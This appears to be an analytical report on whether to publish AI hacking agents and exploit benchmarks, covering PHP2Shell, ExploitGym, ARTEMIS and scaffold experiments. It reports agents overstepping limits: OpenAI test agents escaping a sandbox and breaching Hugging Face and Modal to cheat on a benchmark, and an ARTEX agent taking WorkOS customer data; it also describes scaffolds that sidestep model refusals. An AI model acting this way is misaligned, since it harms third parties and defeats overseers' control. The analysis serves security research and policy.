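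More recently, CrowdStrike's threat hunting report (2026) found that 88% of the exploitation it saw from January to June 2026 of flaws with a public proof of concept came within 48 hours of the code's release. That is a strong warning for companies deciding how quickly to patch, but it does not establish that the code caused the attacks. CrowdStrike gives no matching figure for flaws without public code, and attackers may exploit those just as soon after disclosure.

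CrowdStrike's published summaries also omit the sample size and whether the 88% counts attacks or flaws. If it counts attacks, one widely exploited flaw could account for much of the total. After the disclosure of React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, CrowdStrike followed up more than 800 leads at over 80 victims in four days. If the count covers only flaws disclosed in those six months, it also overrepresents quick attacks, because slower ones would fall after the end of June.

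The company's wording is also inconsistent. In its press release, it first says that Chinese-linked groups attacked within 24 hours of a proof of concept, but later says within 24 hours of disclosure. If the disclosure came first, those groups may never have used the public code.

CrowdStrike's better evidence is a single case. On 29 April 2026 a Linux flaw became public, and a researcher released a proof of concept the same day. CrowdStrike saw widespread use of the exploit the next day. About 94% of the activity it recorded in the first 24 hours was testing based on the public code, so the code did shape the early activity. A group linked to Belarus was active just over 20 hours after disclosure. But testing is not the same as breaking in, and some of it may have come from owners checking their own machines. Since the description and the code came out together, the case can't show how long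 attackers would have needed with the description alone.

### PHP2Shell

The PHP flaws were a harder test of coordinated disclosure. The developers planned to release the fix on 22 October 2026, after weeks of private work with the companies that distribute PHP. But the flaws' catalogue numbers began to spread online on the afternoon of 20 October. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* identifies one early source as a self-employed consultant who wanted to warn other administrators. The consultant's contact had said there was no embargo, after hearing the same from someone else.

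The numbers contained no technical details. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) describes what followed. The PHP developers moved the release forward a day and told administrators to get ready. Neither their notice nor Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) described the flaws. Half an hour later, Calif accidentally posted a video of its exploit working, then deleted it, but copies were already circulating. The next morning Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software packages, published versions containing the fix more than six hours early. The PHP Foundation protested that attackers could now study the fix while most owners had nothing to install.

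Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, apologised but also defended the decision. According to 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP*, he believed that attackers were already trying to use the flaws, and he said it was a grey area how much evidence justifies breaking an embargo. Others disputed his evidence at the time, but he may have been right about the attackers. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* reports that Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. One attempt on a decoy doesn't show that releasing the fix six hours early did more good than harm.

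Several governments took websites offline as a precaution, and attack attempts soon ran into the millions. As of 26 October, nobody had reported widespread exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One network of decoy servers had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had recorded 35 successful attacks on his own decoys, whose setup made the exploit easier to use. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had withdrawn its claim that attackers used the flaws against a European government agency.

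But attackers had already taken over 25 Palo Alto Networks firewalls and management servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea on 23 and 24 October. One of the affected networks belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. The security firm Dream, which uncovered the campaign, suspects a Chinese state group. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Actor Compromises US Government Network Via Chained PHP2Shell* reports that Palo Alto Networks confirmed Dream's findings on 29 October. Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026) adds that the researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of a ransomware group using PHP2Shell against Palo Alto Networks firewalls.

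The Dream case shows how much work it takes to turn a published flaw into a break-in. The attackers prepared their exploit separately for nine versions of the firewall software and combined it with a Linux flaw that had been public since May. Even then, only about 10% of attempts succeeded, Dream's Kfir Fleischer told Cybernews (*China-linked hackers exploit PHP2Shell to breach US government network*). Dream also found signs that the attackers had used AI, including a coding agent and hacking tools set up to run on Chinese models, but it is unclear how much of the work the AI did.

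Less skilled attackers mostly failed. In November ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, chiefly on Palo Alto firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet, though Card warned that earlier ones might still be discovered. Many of the proofs of concept in circulation were AI-written and didn't work on real servers. The same leak would have done much more harm if the flaw had been easier to exploit. Trail of Bits, a security firm, had an exploit that its chief executive described as "production-grade" and effective against standard setups, but it kept the code private. If his description is accurate, that decision may have mattered more than the leak, because most attackers lacked reliable code.

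Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026), published on 19 November, cites an estimate by the internet-scanning company Censys that PHP2Shell exposed more than 50 million servers and that over half were still unpatched. Akamai had quoted estimates of two to five million, so the total depends heavily on what each company counts. However, IPinfo's cloud figures are consistent with Censys's, and two thirds of the unpatched cloud sites in its sample were already at least four PHP versions behind before the flaws became public. A reliable exploit published now would still work on many servers.

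## What research groups released and withheld with their hacking agents and benchmarks

University groups began publishing AI hacking agents in 2023, before there were agreed rules for releasing software that writes its own exploits. Existing customs for releasing exploit code were only partly useful, because delaying an agent's release does little to make it safer. Each group decided for itself whether to release the agent's code and prompts, the practice targets, the solutions and the logs.

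### PentestGPT

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) described one of the earliest of these systems in *PentestGPT* and put the system on GitHub. At first, it suggested steps for a human tester, who carried them out and fed the results back. Models used alone tended to forget earlier findings during a long test, so PentestGPT split the work into three modules. One kept a tree of finished and open tasks, another turned the next task into exact operations, and the third condensed the output of the testing tools.

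The group also published its benchmark, which broke 13 practice machines into 182 steps. PentestGPT completed 58.6% more steps than GPT-4 did alone. It solved four of ten other practice machines for $131.50 in model fees and placed 24th of 248 teams in a CTF contest.

Deng and colleagues said they published the benchmark "to foster community development", and they cited the project's 6,200 GitHub stars in nine months as a sign of its value. Stars are only bookmarks, so they don't show whether testers or intruders used the project. The group wanted to eventually build a fully automated framework for users without deep security knowledge. A small firm with no security staff would welcome that, but Thompson's side in the 2019 dispute had objected to attack tools because they spared intruders skilled work. The early version probably helped novice attackers little, because a person still had to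 run every step and six of the ten machines went unsolved.

### The Illinois papers of 2024

Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published three papers on hacking agents in 2024 and withheld the key parts of each agent. The first, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites*, tested agents on mock websites. The researchers told OpenAI about the results before publication and decided not to release detailed steps for reproducing them.

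In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested an agent on real software in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. A one-day vulnerability is a publicly known flaw that some owners have not yet patched. The group rebuilt 15 of them in isolated copies of the affected programs and gave the agent the public description of each. The agent could browse, search the web, edit files and run code. Its program was 91 lines long, including debugging and logging.

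| System | Flaws exploited within five tries | Success rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the public description | 87% | 40% |
| GPT-4 without the description | 7% | – |
| GPT-3.5 with the description | 0% | 0% |
| Eight open-weight models with the description | 0% | 0% |
| Two open-source scanners, ZAP and Metasploit | 0% | – |

These results are dated because they describe the models of early 2024, when only one of the ten tested could exploit any of the flaws. The sample was also small, with 87% representing 13 flaws and 7% representing one. Memory of the training data doesn't explain GPT-4's success, because it exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended. But the agent could search the web, so it may have found published exploit code for some of them. The comparison with the scanners is weak, because Fang and colleagues could not run them on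 several of the flaws.

Without the description, GPT-4's success rate fell to 7% because it identified the right flaw in only a third of cases and exploited only one of those it found. Fang and colleagues put the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit. They estimated that a human expert would cost roughly $25, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour.

OpenAI asked Fang and colleagues not to publish the prompt, so they offered it on request instead. In June 2024 the group posted *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, in which the agents had no description of the flaw. The group withheld both the code and the prompts for that paper because OpenAI had asked it to keep the agents confidential.

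### What withholding the prompt achieved

The withheld prompt for the 91-line agent was 1,056 tokens, or about 800 words. The paper named the software library and the standard loop behind the agent, listed its tools and described the prompt in general terms. Anyone who could build the rest of the agent could have written their own prompt, though perhaps a worse one.

The best argument for withholding the prompt comes from Fang and colleagues' comparison of their agent with a similar one tested by researchers at Google DeepMind, which seemed to perform much worse. Fang and colleagues guessed that the prompt made most of the difference, but they didn't test this. If they were right, publishing the prompt would have saved a novice much trial and error. The novice would still have needed GPT-4, the only model that worked, so OpenAI's control over access to it was a much stronger barrier than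 the missing prompt.

Any protection from keeping the prompt secret also lasted only about a year. By March 2025, Claude Code, with simple prompting by Palisade, was solving 19 of 20 challenges in a hacking contest. Secrecy could have stopped only people who had GPT-4 and could run a short program but could not write good instructions for it. There were probably few of them, though nobody has counted.

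The team of agents in the June paper had more parts to withhold. The conference version, published under the same title (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2026), describes a planner, a manager and six specialist agents, each with its own tools and five or six reference documents. With GPT-4, the system had a 42% success rate within five tries on 14 flaws it had no prior information about. Removing the planning hierarchy cut success per run to a thirteenth of its previous level. The paper includes a diagram of that hierarchy, so the most valuable idea was public and an imitator would only have to build the system. That would take more work than writing an 800-word prompt, but a competent programmer could do it.

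Withholding details made results harder for other researchers to interpret and check. Fang and colleagues complained that they could not explain the gap between their results and DeepMind's because the details of DeepMind's agent were not public. Their own readers had the same problem, because without the prompt they could not work out how much of the 87% success rate came from GPT-4, how much from the instructions and how much from exploit code on the web. Fang and colleagues offered the prompt on request, which helped, but they still chose who could check their work. Shahriar and colleagues nevertheless use both the 87% and the $8.80 as evidence that agents make attacks cheaper.

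### Benchmarks and the agents that came with them

Other groups published most or all of their test kits. Cybench, a 2024 benchmark led by Stanford researchers, contains 40 tasks from professional CTF contests, divided into smaller steps. The team released the tasks, their agent and records of its runs. They acknowledged that the agent could help attackers as well as testers, but published it, citing transparency and reproducibility.

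A group at New York University released 200 CTF tasks and an agent that attempts them as a shared platform for developing and testing such agents. Some of the same researchers worked on a later agent, EnIGMA, whose code is also public. Shahriar and colleagues credit EnIGMA's strong results on Cybench to added tools, including a debugger and a utility for connecting to servers. Such tools also work on real targets, so EnIGMA's release was more useful to attackers than the tasks were.

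The nonprofit Apart Research introduced the Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB) in 2024, with 15 purpose-made challenges and the software to run them. The 3CB paper criticized companies and governments for testing models' hacking ability without showing how, so keeping its own method secret would have undercut its argument.

Publishing the solution to a CTF task gives an attacker almost nothing, because the flaw exists only in the exercise. It does harm the benchmark, since a model can memorise the answer or look it up. Tasks built on real flaws are riskier. *CVE-Bench* (2025), from Kang's group and others, uses 40 critical flaws in real web applications. A public port of it has a permissive licence and includes the vulnerable applications and a Linux machine with standard security tools. Kang's group had kept its agents secret but was willing to publish targets for them, which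 is reasonably consistent because a practice target can't be used to attack anyone.

AISI's Inspect platform, which has been open source since 2024, is the least specialised of these releases. Any competent programmer could write its plain agent loop and simple CTF example in a day, so the release helps attackers very little.

### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark of 898 tasks built from real flaws in 161 open-source projects, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and the Linux kernel. Academic researchers at Berkeley and three other institutions designed it, while co-authors at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback and access to models. Each task starts with an input that triggers a known flaw, often crashing the program. The agent must turn this input into an exploit that runs its own code and reads a hidden flag. A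 second agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

The researchers switched off the target's standard defences, gave each agent two hours and ran the models without misuse filters under programmes for approved security research. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120. The five other models solved between 4 and 54 each. The researchers then switched the defences back on and repeated all 369 successful attempts, of which 69 still worked. With OpenAI's default filters restored, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit.

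The researchers ran ordinary coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, without special exploitation tools, so the benchmark has no hacking scaffold to steal. The newsletter writer kenhuangus reports that its code is on GitHub under a permissive licence. According to the paper, complete solutions to the tasks aren't broadly available, which makes them harder for models to memorise.

### How well the authors justified their choices

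*LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* concludes that the downsides of a public release outweigh the benefits, and its only support is that security researchers usually describe an attack without releasing the code. That custom is looser than the paper implies, because Metasploit has distributed working exploits since 2003. Fang and colleagues give a specific reason, OpenAI's request, but do not say what harm OpenAI feared. They also cite the decision to withhold details of GPT-3, which shows that others had withheld information but not that doing so helped. Deng and colleagues want to foster a community, but they do not weigh that benefit against any harm.

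Wang and colleagues give the best-supported justification, because outsiders can check much of it. They took all their data from public sources and included only flaws that the software's makers had already fixed. They promise to withhold any new flaw the tests uncover until a patch is available or 90 days have passed. Their claim that the benchmark "serves a constructive role" is an opinion, but the results support it by showing which models can build exploits and which defences stop them.

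The researchers' case for release still has gaps. A fix from the maker protects only owners who install it, as the slow patching of PHP2Shell showed. For some flaws no triggering input was public, so the researchers used Claude to write one, giving attackers a starting point they would otherwise have had to produce themselves. Mythos Preview also captured 69 flags, and GPT-5.5 captured 90, by exploiting a weakness other than the assigned one. The researchers promised to disclose any new weaknesses privately, but that promise doesn't bind others who run the published benchmark.

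Their statement also leaves out the risk that attackers could use ExploitGym for training. ExploitGym reports success or failure automatically, so an attacker with enough computing power could use it to train a better agent by trial and error.

### The survey and the call for defenders to build hacking agents

Shahriar and colleagues' survey, first posted in 2025 and since revised, classes 60 (53%) of 113 systems that apply AI agents to security as offensive or dual-use. A rule against publishing anything an attacker could use would therefore cover about half the field. The category is broad, though, and includes tools that only look for flaws. The figure also doesn't show how many of the 60 anyone can download.

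The survey also counts 52 papers on vulnerability discovery and 50 on exploitation, but only 13 on what an intruder does after breaking in. Two cover keeping a foothold and three cover stealing data. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that ethical worries and the models' limits both contribute to this shortage. Academic tools are therefore less complete than a product like Cobalt Strike, which is made for the later stages. However, 39 of the 47 offensive systems ran from start to finish with little or no human approval, compared with five of the 35 defensive ones.

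Some researchers think the field should build more offensive agents. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that tailored break-ins used to take so much expert time that criminals reserved them for valuable targets and hit everyone else with generic attacks. Agents reduce the expert time needed, and an agent that usually fails can still make money if each attempt is cheap and there are thousands of targets.

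Zhuo and colleagues argue that the safeguards AI companies rely on won't stop an attacker who can run an open-weight model and remove its safety training. They conclude that defenders should build attacking agents to learn how attacks will happen. They also want benchmarks that cover whole attacks, and agents that learn from practice in addition to following prompts.

Despite its title, the paper opposes releasing strong hacking agents openly. It proposes grading each version by its measured ability and keeping the dangerous ones in isolated, audited test ranges. Only defensive agents, trained on what the attacking agents had found, would be released to the public.

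Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals may be slow to adopt unreliable agents. That was plausible in February 2026, but in November Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) listed both criminal and state-backed users of ARTEX alone. To the objection that AI progress might stall, they reply that existing models already strain defences, and the ExploitGym results published three months after their paper support this.

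Zhuo and colleagues' plan for controlling the agents is less convincing. They dismiss access controls on models partly because restricted models can leak or be copied, but a restricted hacking agent can leak too. Restricting the agents might still usefully delay their spread, but the paper doesn't estimate for how long.

Their plan also assumes that the public half can be purely defensive. But it would produce regression tests, which check that a fixed flaw stays fixed, and these can help attackers target anyone who hasn't installed the patch. ExploitGym's builders took the starting inputs for some of their browser tasks from regression tests that Chrome's developers had published with their fixes. In one browser task, GPT-5.4 turned a five-line input that caused only a harmless error in the released version into a full exploit. It failed once the researchers restored the browser's defences.

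### Two tests that reached live systems

The plan also requires the test range to contain the agent. In two incidents in 2026, an agent left an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. It got out through a software flaw in one case, and nobody has made the route public in the other.

The July incident began while OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure how well a combination of its models could exploit flaws, with its misuse filters off and the models' tendency to refuse reduced. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that the agents also got into a sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. SC World's *Dead drops in public* counts roughly 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July and reports that the agents gained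 administrator control over several of Hugging Face's internal server clusters.

OpenAI and Hugging Face both describe the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test by finding its solutions. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents had joined the attack, but that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Either way, keeping the solutions private had protected the benchmark from memorisation but had not stopped agents from looking for them.

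Jingxuan He, one of the benchmark's authors, told Doan and Anderson that the team had expected cheating and built a way to detect it, but that earlier models had cheated only inside the sandbox. Part of the route ran through a Modal account that held material from CyberGym, an older published benchmark by the same Berkeley group. Whoever set up the account had left it open to anyone on the internet, and Jingxuan He did not know who that was. Authors who release a benchmark can't make its users secure their copies, another risk that ExploitGym's impact statement doesn't mention.

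OpenAI published its account of the attack on 21 July, and Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 27 July. He called for more secure testing software and for evaluations that account for models leaving their intended path. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported.

ExploitGym supplied the goal, but the ability to break in came from OpenAI's models and the software around them, and withholding the benchmark would not have removed it. The case is therefore stronger evidence about testing powerful models with their safeguards off than about publishing benchmarks.

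The October incident involved ARTEX, a tool anyone could download. A security researcher was running cybersecurity benchmarks with it when the agent got into WorkOS, a company that sells software to developers. According to Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), the agent reached an internal application used by sales staff and took customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and details of past conversations. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. WorkOS noticed only on 30 October, after the bulk download had finished.

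The researcher came forward and said that the break-in was an accident and that the data had been deleted and not shared. An independent investigator matched the researcher's records to WorkOS's logs, so the link to the ARTEX run is well supported, but the only evidence for the deletion is the researcher's word. menow.fr's *Un agent IA a accédé aux données de WorkOS* points out that WorkOS had left an internal tool on the public internet with weak protection, so the incident was not only a matter of an AI out of control. The case is therefore poor evidence that ARTEX can break into a well-defended company, but it does show that an agent set up for a benchmark can find a badly protected system and take its data without anyone intending it.

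WorkOS has since blocked internet access to all its internally developed tools and replaced the credentials for connected services. According to Help Net Security, the company has also started running ARTEX against its own internet-facing systems, the kind of authorised testing the tool was built for.

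## Experiments on how much the scaffold adds

Since 2025, several groups have tried to measure how much hacking scaffolds add by changing the scaffold, the model or both and counting what the agent broke into. Their results range from no measurable gain to a gain large enough that agents that had failed on almost every test network broke into most of them.

### What $36 of computing can add

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, asked how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent with little computing power and no outside help. They put Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model built for programming, into the scaffold that the New York University group had released with its 200 CTF tasks. They tested it on those tasks, on Cybench's 40 tasks and on InterCode CTF, which has 100 tasks from a high-school competition. They dropped 10 InterCode tasks as unsolvable and split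 the other 90 into 54 for practice and 36 for testing.

They argue that hacking suits this kind of self-improvement because success is easy to verify, so the attacker's software can identify successful attempts without a human judge and build on them. Cybercrime can also pay well enough to cover a large computing bill.

Attackers can't reset most live targets and may get only one try, which limits the method. But they can study a target, build a copy and practise on it.

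Wei and colleagues tried five ways of improving the agent.

| Method | What the attacker does | Use on a target that allows one try |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts | Starts over until an attempt succeeds | None |
| Longer attempts | Allows more rounds of action and feedback | Some, but the agent can't undo a bad step |
| Prompt refinement | Has the model rewrite the task instructions after each failure | None |
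| Self-training | Trains the model on its own successful practice runs | Full |
| Workflow refinement | Has the model redesign the scaffold's planning and tool use, and keeps the versions that do best in practice | Full |

They scored repeated attempts with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It equals 1 minus the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain no success. With 3 successes in 12 runs, 126 of the 495 possible sets of four runs contain no success, so pass@4 is 1 − 126/495, or about 0.75, compared with 0.25 for one attempt. The formula doesn't work for prompt refinement, where each attempt depends on the last, so there they counted the tasks solved within k attempts.

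More attempts and longer attempts raised scores on all three sets of tasks, but each addition helped less than the one before. In long attempts the agent often got stuck repeating a command that had already failed. Prompt refinement did better than plain retries, although it used only one extra call to the model each time.

Self-training used only 33 successful runs from the practice tasks. After five passes over them, the model did better than the original on test tasks it had not seen. After ten passes, it was more likely to solve a practice task on its first try, but its attempts had become so alike that retrying helped less. In workflow refinement, the same model redesigned the scaffold and produced versions better than the original, though scores fluctuated from one version to the next.

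On the 36 test tasks, the unimproved agent's success rate with one attempt was 0.58. Eight hours of computing on one high-end Nvidia chip, costing under $36, raised performance by more than 40%. If that increase is relative to the baseline, as the wording suggests, the agent went from solving about 21 tasks to at least 29. Much of the gain came from retrying, since the baseline allowed one attempt and the improved agent could have several. An attacker with a single try would get less for the money, because self-training and workflow refinement need a lot of computing before they improve results.

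Both sides of the release debate can use this study. It shows that scaffolds matter, because redesigning the workflow improved the agent without any change to the model. It also shows that an attacker can improve a scaffold cheaply, without waiting for somebody to publish a better one. But Wei and colleagues began with a public scaffold and did not test an attacker who had only the model, so their results don't show what withholding the first scaffold would have done. They do suggest that withholding an improved version does little once a decent one is public.

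AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network and a 7-step attack against a simulated industrial control system. Each tenfold increase in the token budget improved performance by about the same amount, and AISI saw no plateau.

### ARTEMIS against human testers

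A real penetration test covers thousands of machines over days, unlike the short puzzles in CTF tasks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, December 2025) describes a trial on a large university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers, from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI, paid ten professional testers $2,000 each to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses. They gave the same job to six existing agents and to ARTEMIS, a scaffold they had built.

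ARTEMIS has a supervisor, which keeps a task list and notes and starts sub-agents as needed, and a triage module, which checks whether each finding is real before submitting it. The scaffold writes new instructions for each sub-agent's task. It works in sessions, summarising its progress and clearing the model's memory between them, which lets it run for much longer than other agents.

The researchers scored each finding on its technical difficulty and the harm it could do, and took points off if the tester had not exploited the flaw. They ran two versions of ARTEMIS, one that used GPT-5 throughout and one that used a rotating group of models as supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents.

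| Tester | Place out of 15 | Score | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 1 | 111.4 | 13 of 13 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 2 | 95.2 | 9 of 11 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 7 | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 38.6 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent (Cybench's agent), Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 23.6 | 4 of 7 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |

Three other agents found nothing and don't appear in the ranking. Claude Code and MAPTA, a multi-agent web-testing system, refused the task. Incalmo, a toolkit from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic, stalled while still exploring the network.

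The scaffold had a large effect on GPT-5's score, which was 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex, 19.4 in CyAgent and zero in MAPTA and Incalmo. The model mattered at least as much, since changing the models inside ARTEMIS raised the score from 53.2 to 95.2. Each combination ran once, though, and Lin and colleagues say the trial was too small for statistical tests.

Part of the scaffold effect came from running longer. Codex ended its run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, while ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the researchers scored the first ten. Another part came from avoiding refusals. Claude Code refused the task when running Claude Sonnet 4, but the same model did the work inside ARTEMIS without refusing. Lin and colleagues think Claude Code's focus on software engineering caused the refusals. A scaffold can therefore help an attacker just because the model cooperates in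 it, even if it plans no better than other scaffolds.

On Cybench, GPT-5 solved 48.6% of the tasks with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference, about one task, to chance. They had not expected ARTEMIS to help much on single-machine puzzles, because it helps a model plan and work for longer but adds no knowledge of hacking.

The mixed version came second, beating nine of the ten humans, and cost $59 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional. The GPT-5 version beat five and cost $18.21 an hour. The paper's abstract mentions both the second-place finish and the $18 rate, but these belong to different versions.

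ARTEMIS also reported more flaws that weren't there. In one case it reported that default passwords had worked when the server had sent it back to the login page. It struggled with graphical interfaces, and so missed a serious flaw that 80% of the humans found. It tended to report a weakness and move on, while the best humans used the weakness to get further in. When the researchers gave it hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each at least once, so it seems to have more trouble noticing flaws than exploiting them. Its preference for text sometimes helped, as when it broke into an old server that the humans' browsers refused to connect to because the encryption was outdated.

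Conditions also favoured both the human and AI attackers. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the trial does not show that ARTEMIS could carry out such an attack unnoticed.

Lin and colleagues published the code. They argue that without it, defenders must rely on human testers, who are too expensive to employ continuously, or commercial AI products, which are closed and out of reach for many organisations. They also want to give regulators evidence and let other researchers reproduce the results. They consider the added risk from attackers minimal because other agents are already public and such tools are easy to build.

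That last claim is hard to reconcile with their results, in which both versions of ARTEMIS outscored every other agent they tried. The uplift over those agents on this network was considerable. The claim could still be right if a competent attacker could build something similar in a few days, but they don't estimate how long that would take.

### Five ways to organise the agents

ARTEMIS differs from Codex in many ways, so the trial can't show which of its parts helped. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, April 2026) isolated one part, the division of work among several agents. David and Gervais, who had earlier built MAPTA, reported 600 runs on 20 small programs, half of them web services and half compiled C programs, each with one main flaw. They ran every combination of five ways of organising the agents and three models (GPT-5.2, Claude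 Opus 4 and Kimi K2), with and without access to the program's source code. The prompts, tools and budgets stayed the same.

| Organisation | How it works | Flaws found and proved | Cost per proved flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Lists likely flaws and tests them in order | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Independent copies | Three agents work separately, and the scaffold keeps the best result | 64.2% | $0.143 |
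| Voting | Three agents vote on the likeliest flaw, and the scaffold tests the top choice, then the runner-up | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Central planner | A planner picks one likely flaw for a specialist to exploit | 36.7% | $0.115 |
| Hybrid | Two branches each test one candidate | 51.7% | $0.155 |

The three agents in the best organisation never communicate. This amounts to running the single agent three times and keeping the best answer, much like the repeated attempts in the Princeton study, and anyone can do it without a published multi-agent scaffold. The designs in which agents coordinated did no better than the single agent, and some did worse, while costing at least twice as much per proved flaw. The central planner probably did badly because the whole run depended on its first guess.

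The information the agents had mattered more than how they worked together. They proved 67.0% of the flaws when they had the source code and 32.7% when they didn't. They proved 74.3% of the flaws in web services and 25.3% of those in compiled programs, where they often named the right kind of flaw but couldn't make an exploit work. The three models proved similar shares, between 47.5% and 52.0%.

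Each target had only 15 to 44 lines of code, so the experiment can't rule out that coordination between agents helps on a target the size of a university network. David and Gervais present it as a controlled comparison and make no claim about penetration tests in general. Even so, the result makes the number of agents in a published framework a poor guide to how dangerous the framework is.

### RAND's novice with a coding agent

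The research organisation RAND tested an attacker with no purpose-built scaffold and no training. In an earlier study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave people eight hours to work on CTF challenges with help from chatbots running the best models of August 2025. The participants included novices and technical people, some with a cybersecurity background. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges.

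Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models as of April 2026. The operator wrote plain requests that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when programs hung. Claude Code solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. It had refused to take part in the ARTEMIS trial a few months earlier, but that trial involved attacking a live network.

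Between the studies, RAND replaced a chatbot with an agent and the models of 2025 with those of 2026, so we can't tell from its results how much each change contributed. The results do show that a general scaffold that millions of programmers could install was enough for these tasks. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model pick up where a different model had left off on the same target, which saved time and money. An organisation that only partly cleans up after a break-in could therefore make the next attack easier. The handover also means that at least one of the recorded times is shorter than the agent would have needed starting from scratch.

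The report also says that novices will probably be able to exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if they can't already. The CTF challenges only partly support this, because they had no active defenders and every target was designed to be breakable. Sperisen and colleagues accept that future tests need active defenders. According to *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS, real attackers have already built a semi-autonomous hacking agent on Claude Code.

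### Do stronger models need scaffolds less?

Incalmo made no progress on the university network, but earlier tests of it had provided the clearest evidence that a purpose-built scaffold can let models succeed where they otherwise fail. The model decides what to do next, and Incalmo turns that into the exact commands. In 2025 Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, one of them modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. With Incalmo, the models took over five of the networks completely and four partly. Without it, no model completed an attack on any network, and the best result was a single stolen file. The developers had built some of the tools with these networks in mind, so the gain elsewhere would have been smaller.

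By January 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could succeed on a minority of the networks without Incalmo, using only standard open-source tools, according to an Anthropic finding quoted in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026). Anthropic reports that the model completed the Equifax simulation in some trials with only a command line, whereas Sonnet 3.5 had misread the situation and stopped. Withholding Incalmo in 2025 would have delayed attackers with access to the best models by about a year, and somewhat longer on the harder networks.

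In *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary of Kroda Labs ran the most direct test. They gave ordinary coding agents the 104 web-hacking challenges in the XBOW benchmark, published by the company XBOW, and compared the scores with those reported for purpose-built systems using the same or nearly the same model.

| Model | Plain Codex, one attempt | Purpose-built scaffold | Difference |
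|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 76.9% (MAPTA) | 9.6 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 85.0% (PentestGPT V2) | 5.2 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | no matching result | – |

Given two attempts, plain Codex solved 77.9% of the challenges with GPT-5 and 88.5% with GPT-5.2, more than either purpose-built scaffold had. The model upgrades alone added 25 points, far more than any scaffold did. MAPTA's one advantage was its lower cost, about $0.21 per challenge against $0.27 for Codex.

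The shrinking gap fits the idea that better models need less scaffolding, but it rests on two comparisons with two different scaffolds. Dhakal and colleagues took the purpose-built systems' scores from other papers without rerunning them, and they had to repair about 40 of the challenges. They also gave the newer models a bigger budget, although GPT-5.5 would have solved 89 challenges within GPT-5's limit of $0.75 per challenge. The challenges are public, so the models' training data may include discussions of them. Once a plain agent solves 96 of the 104 challenges, a better scaffold can add at most eight.

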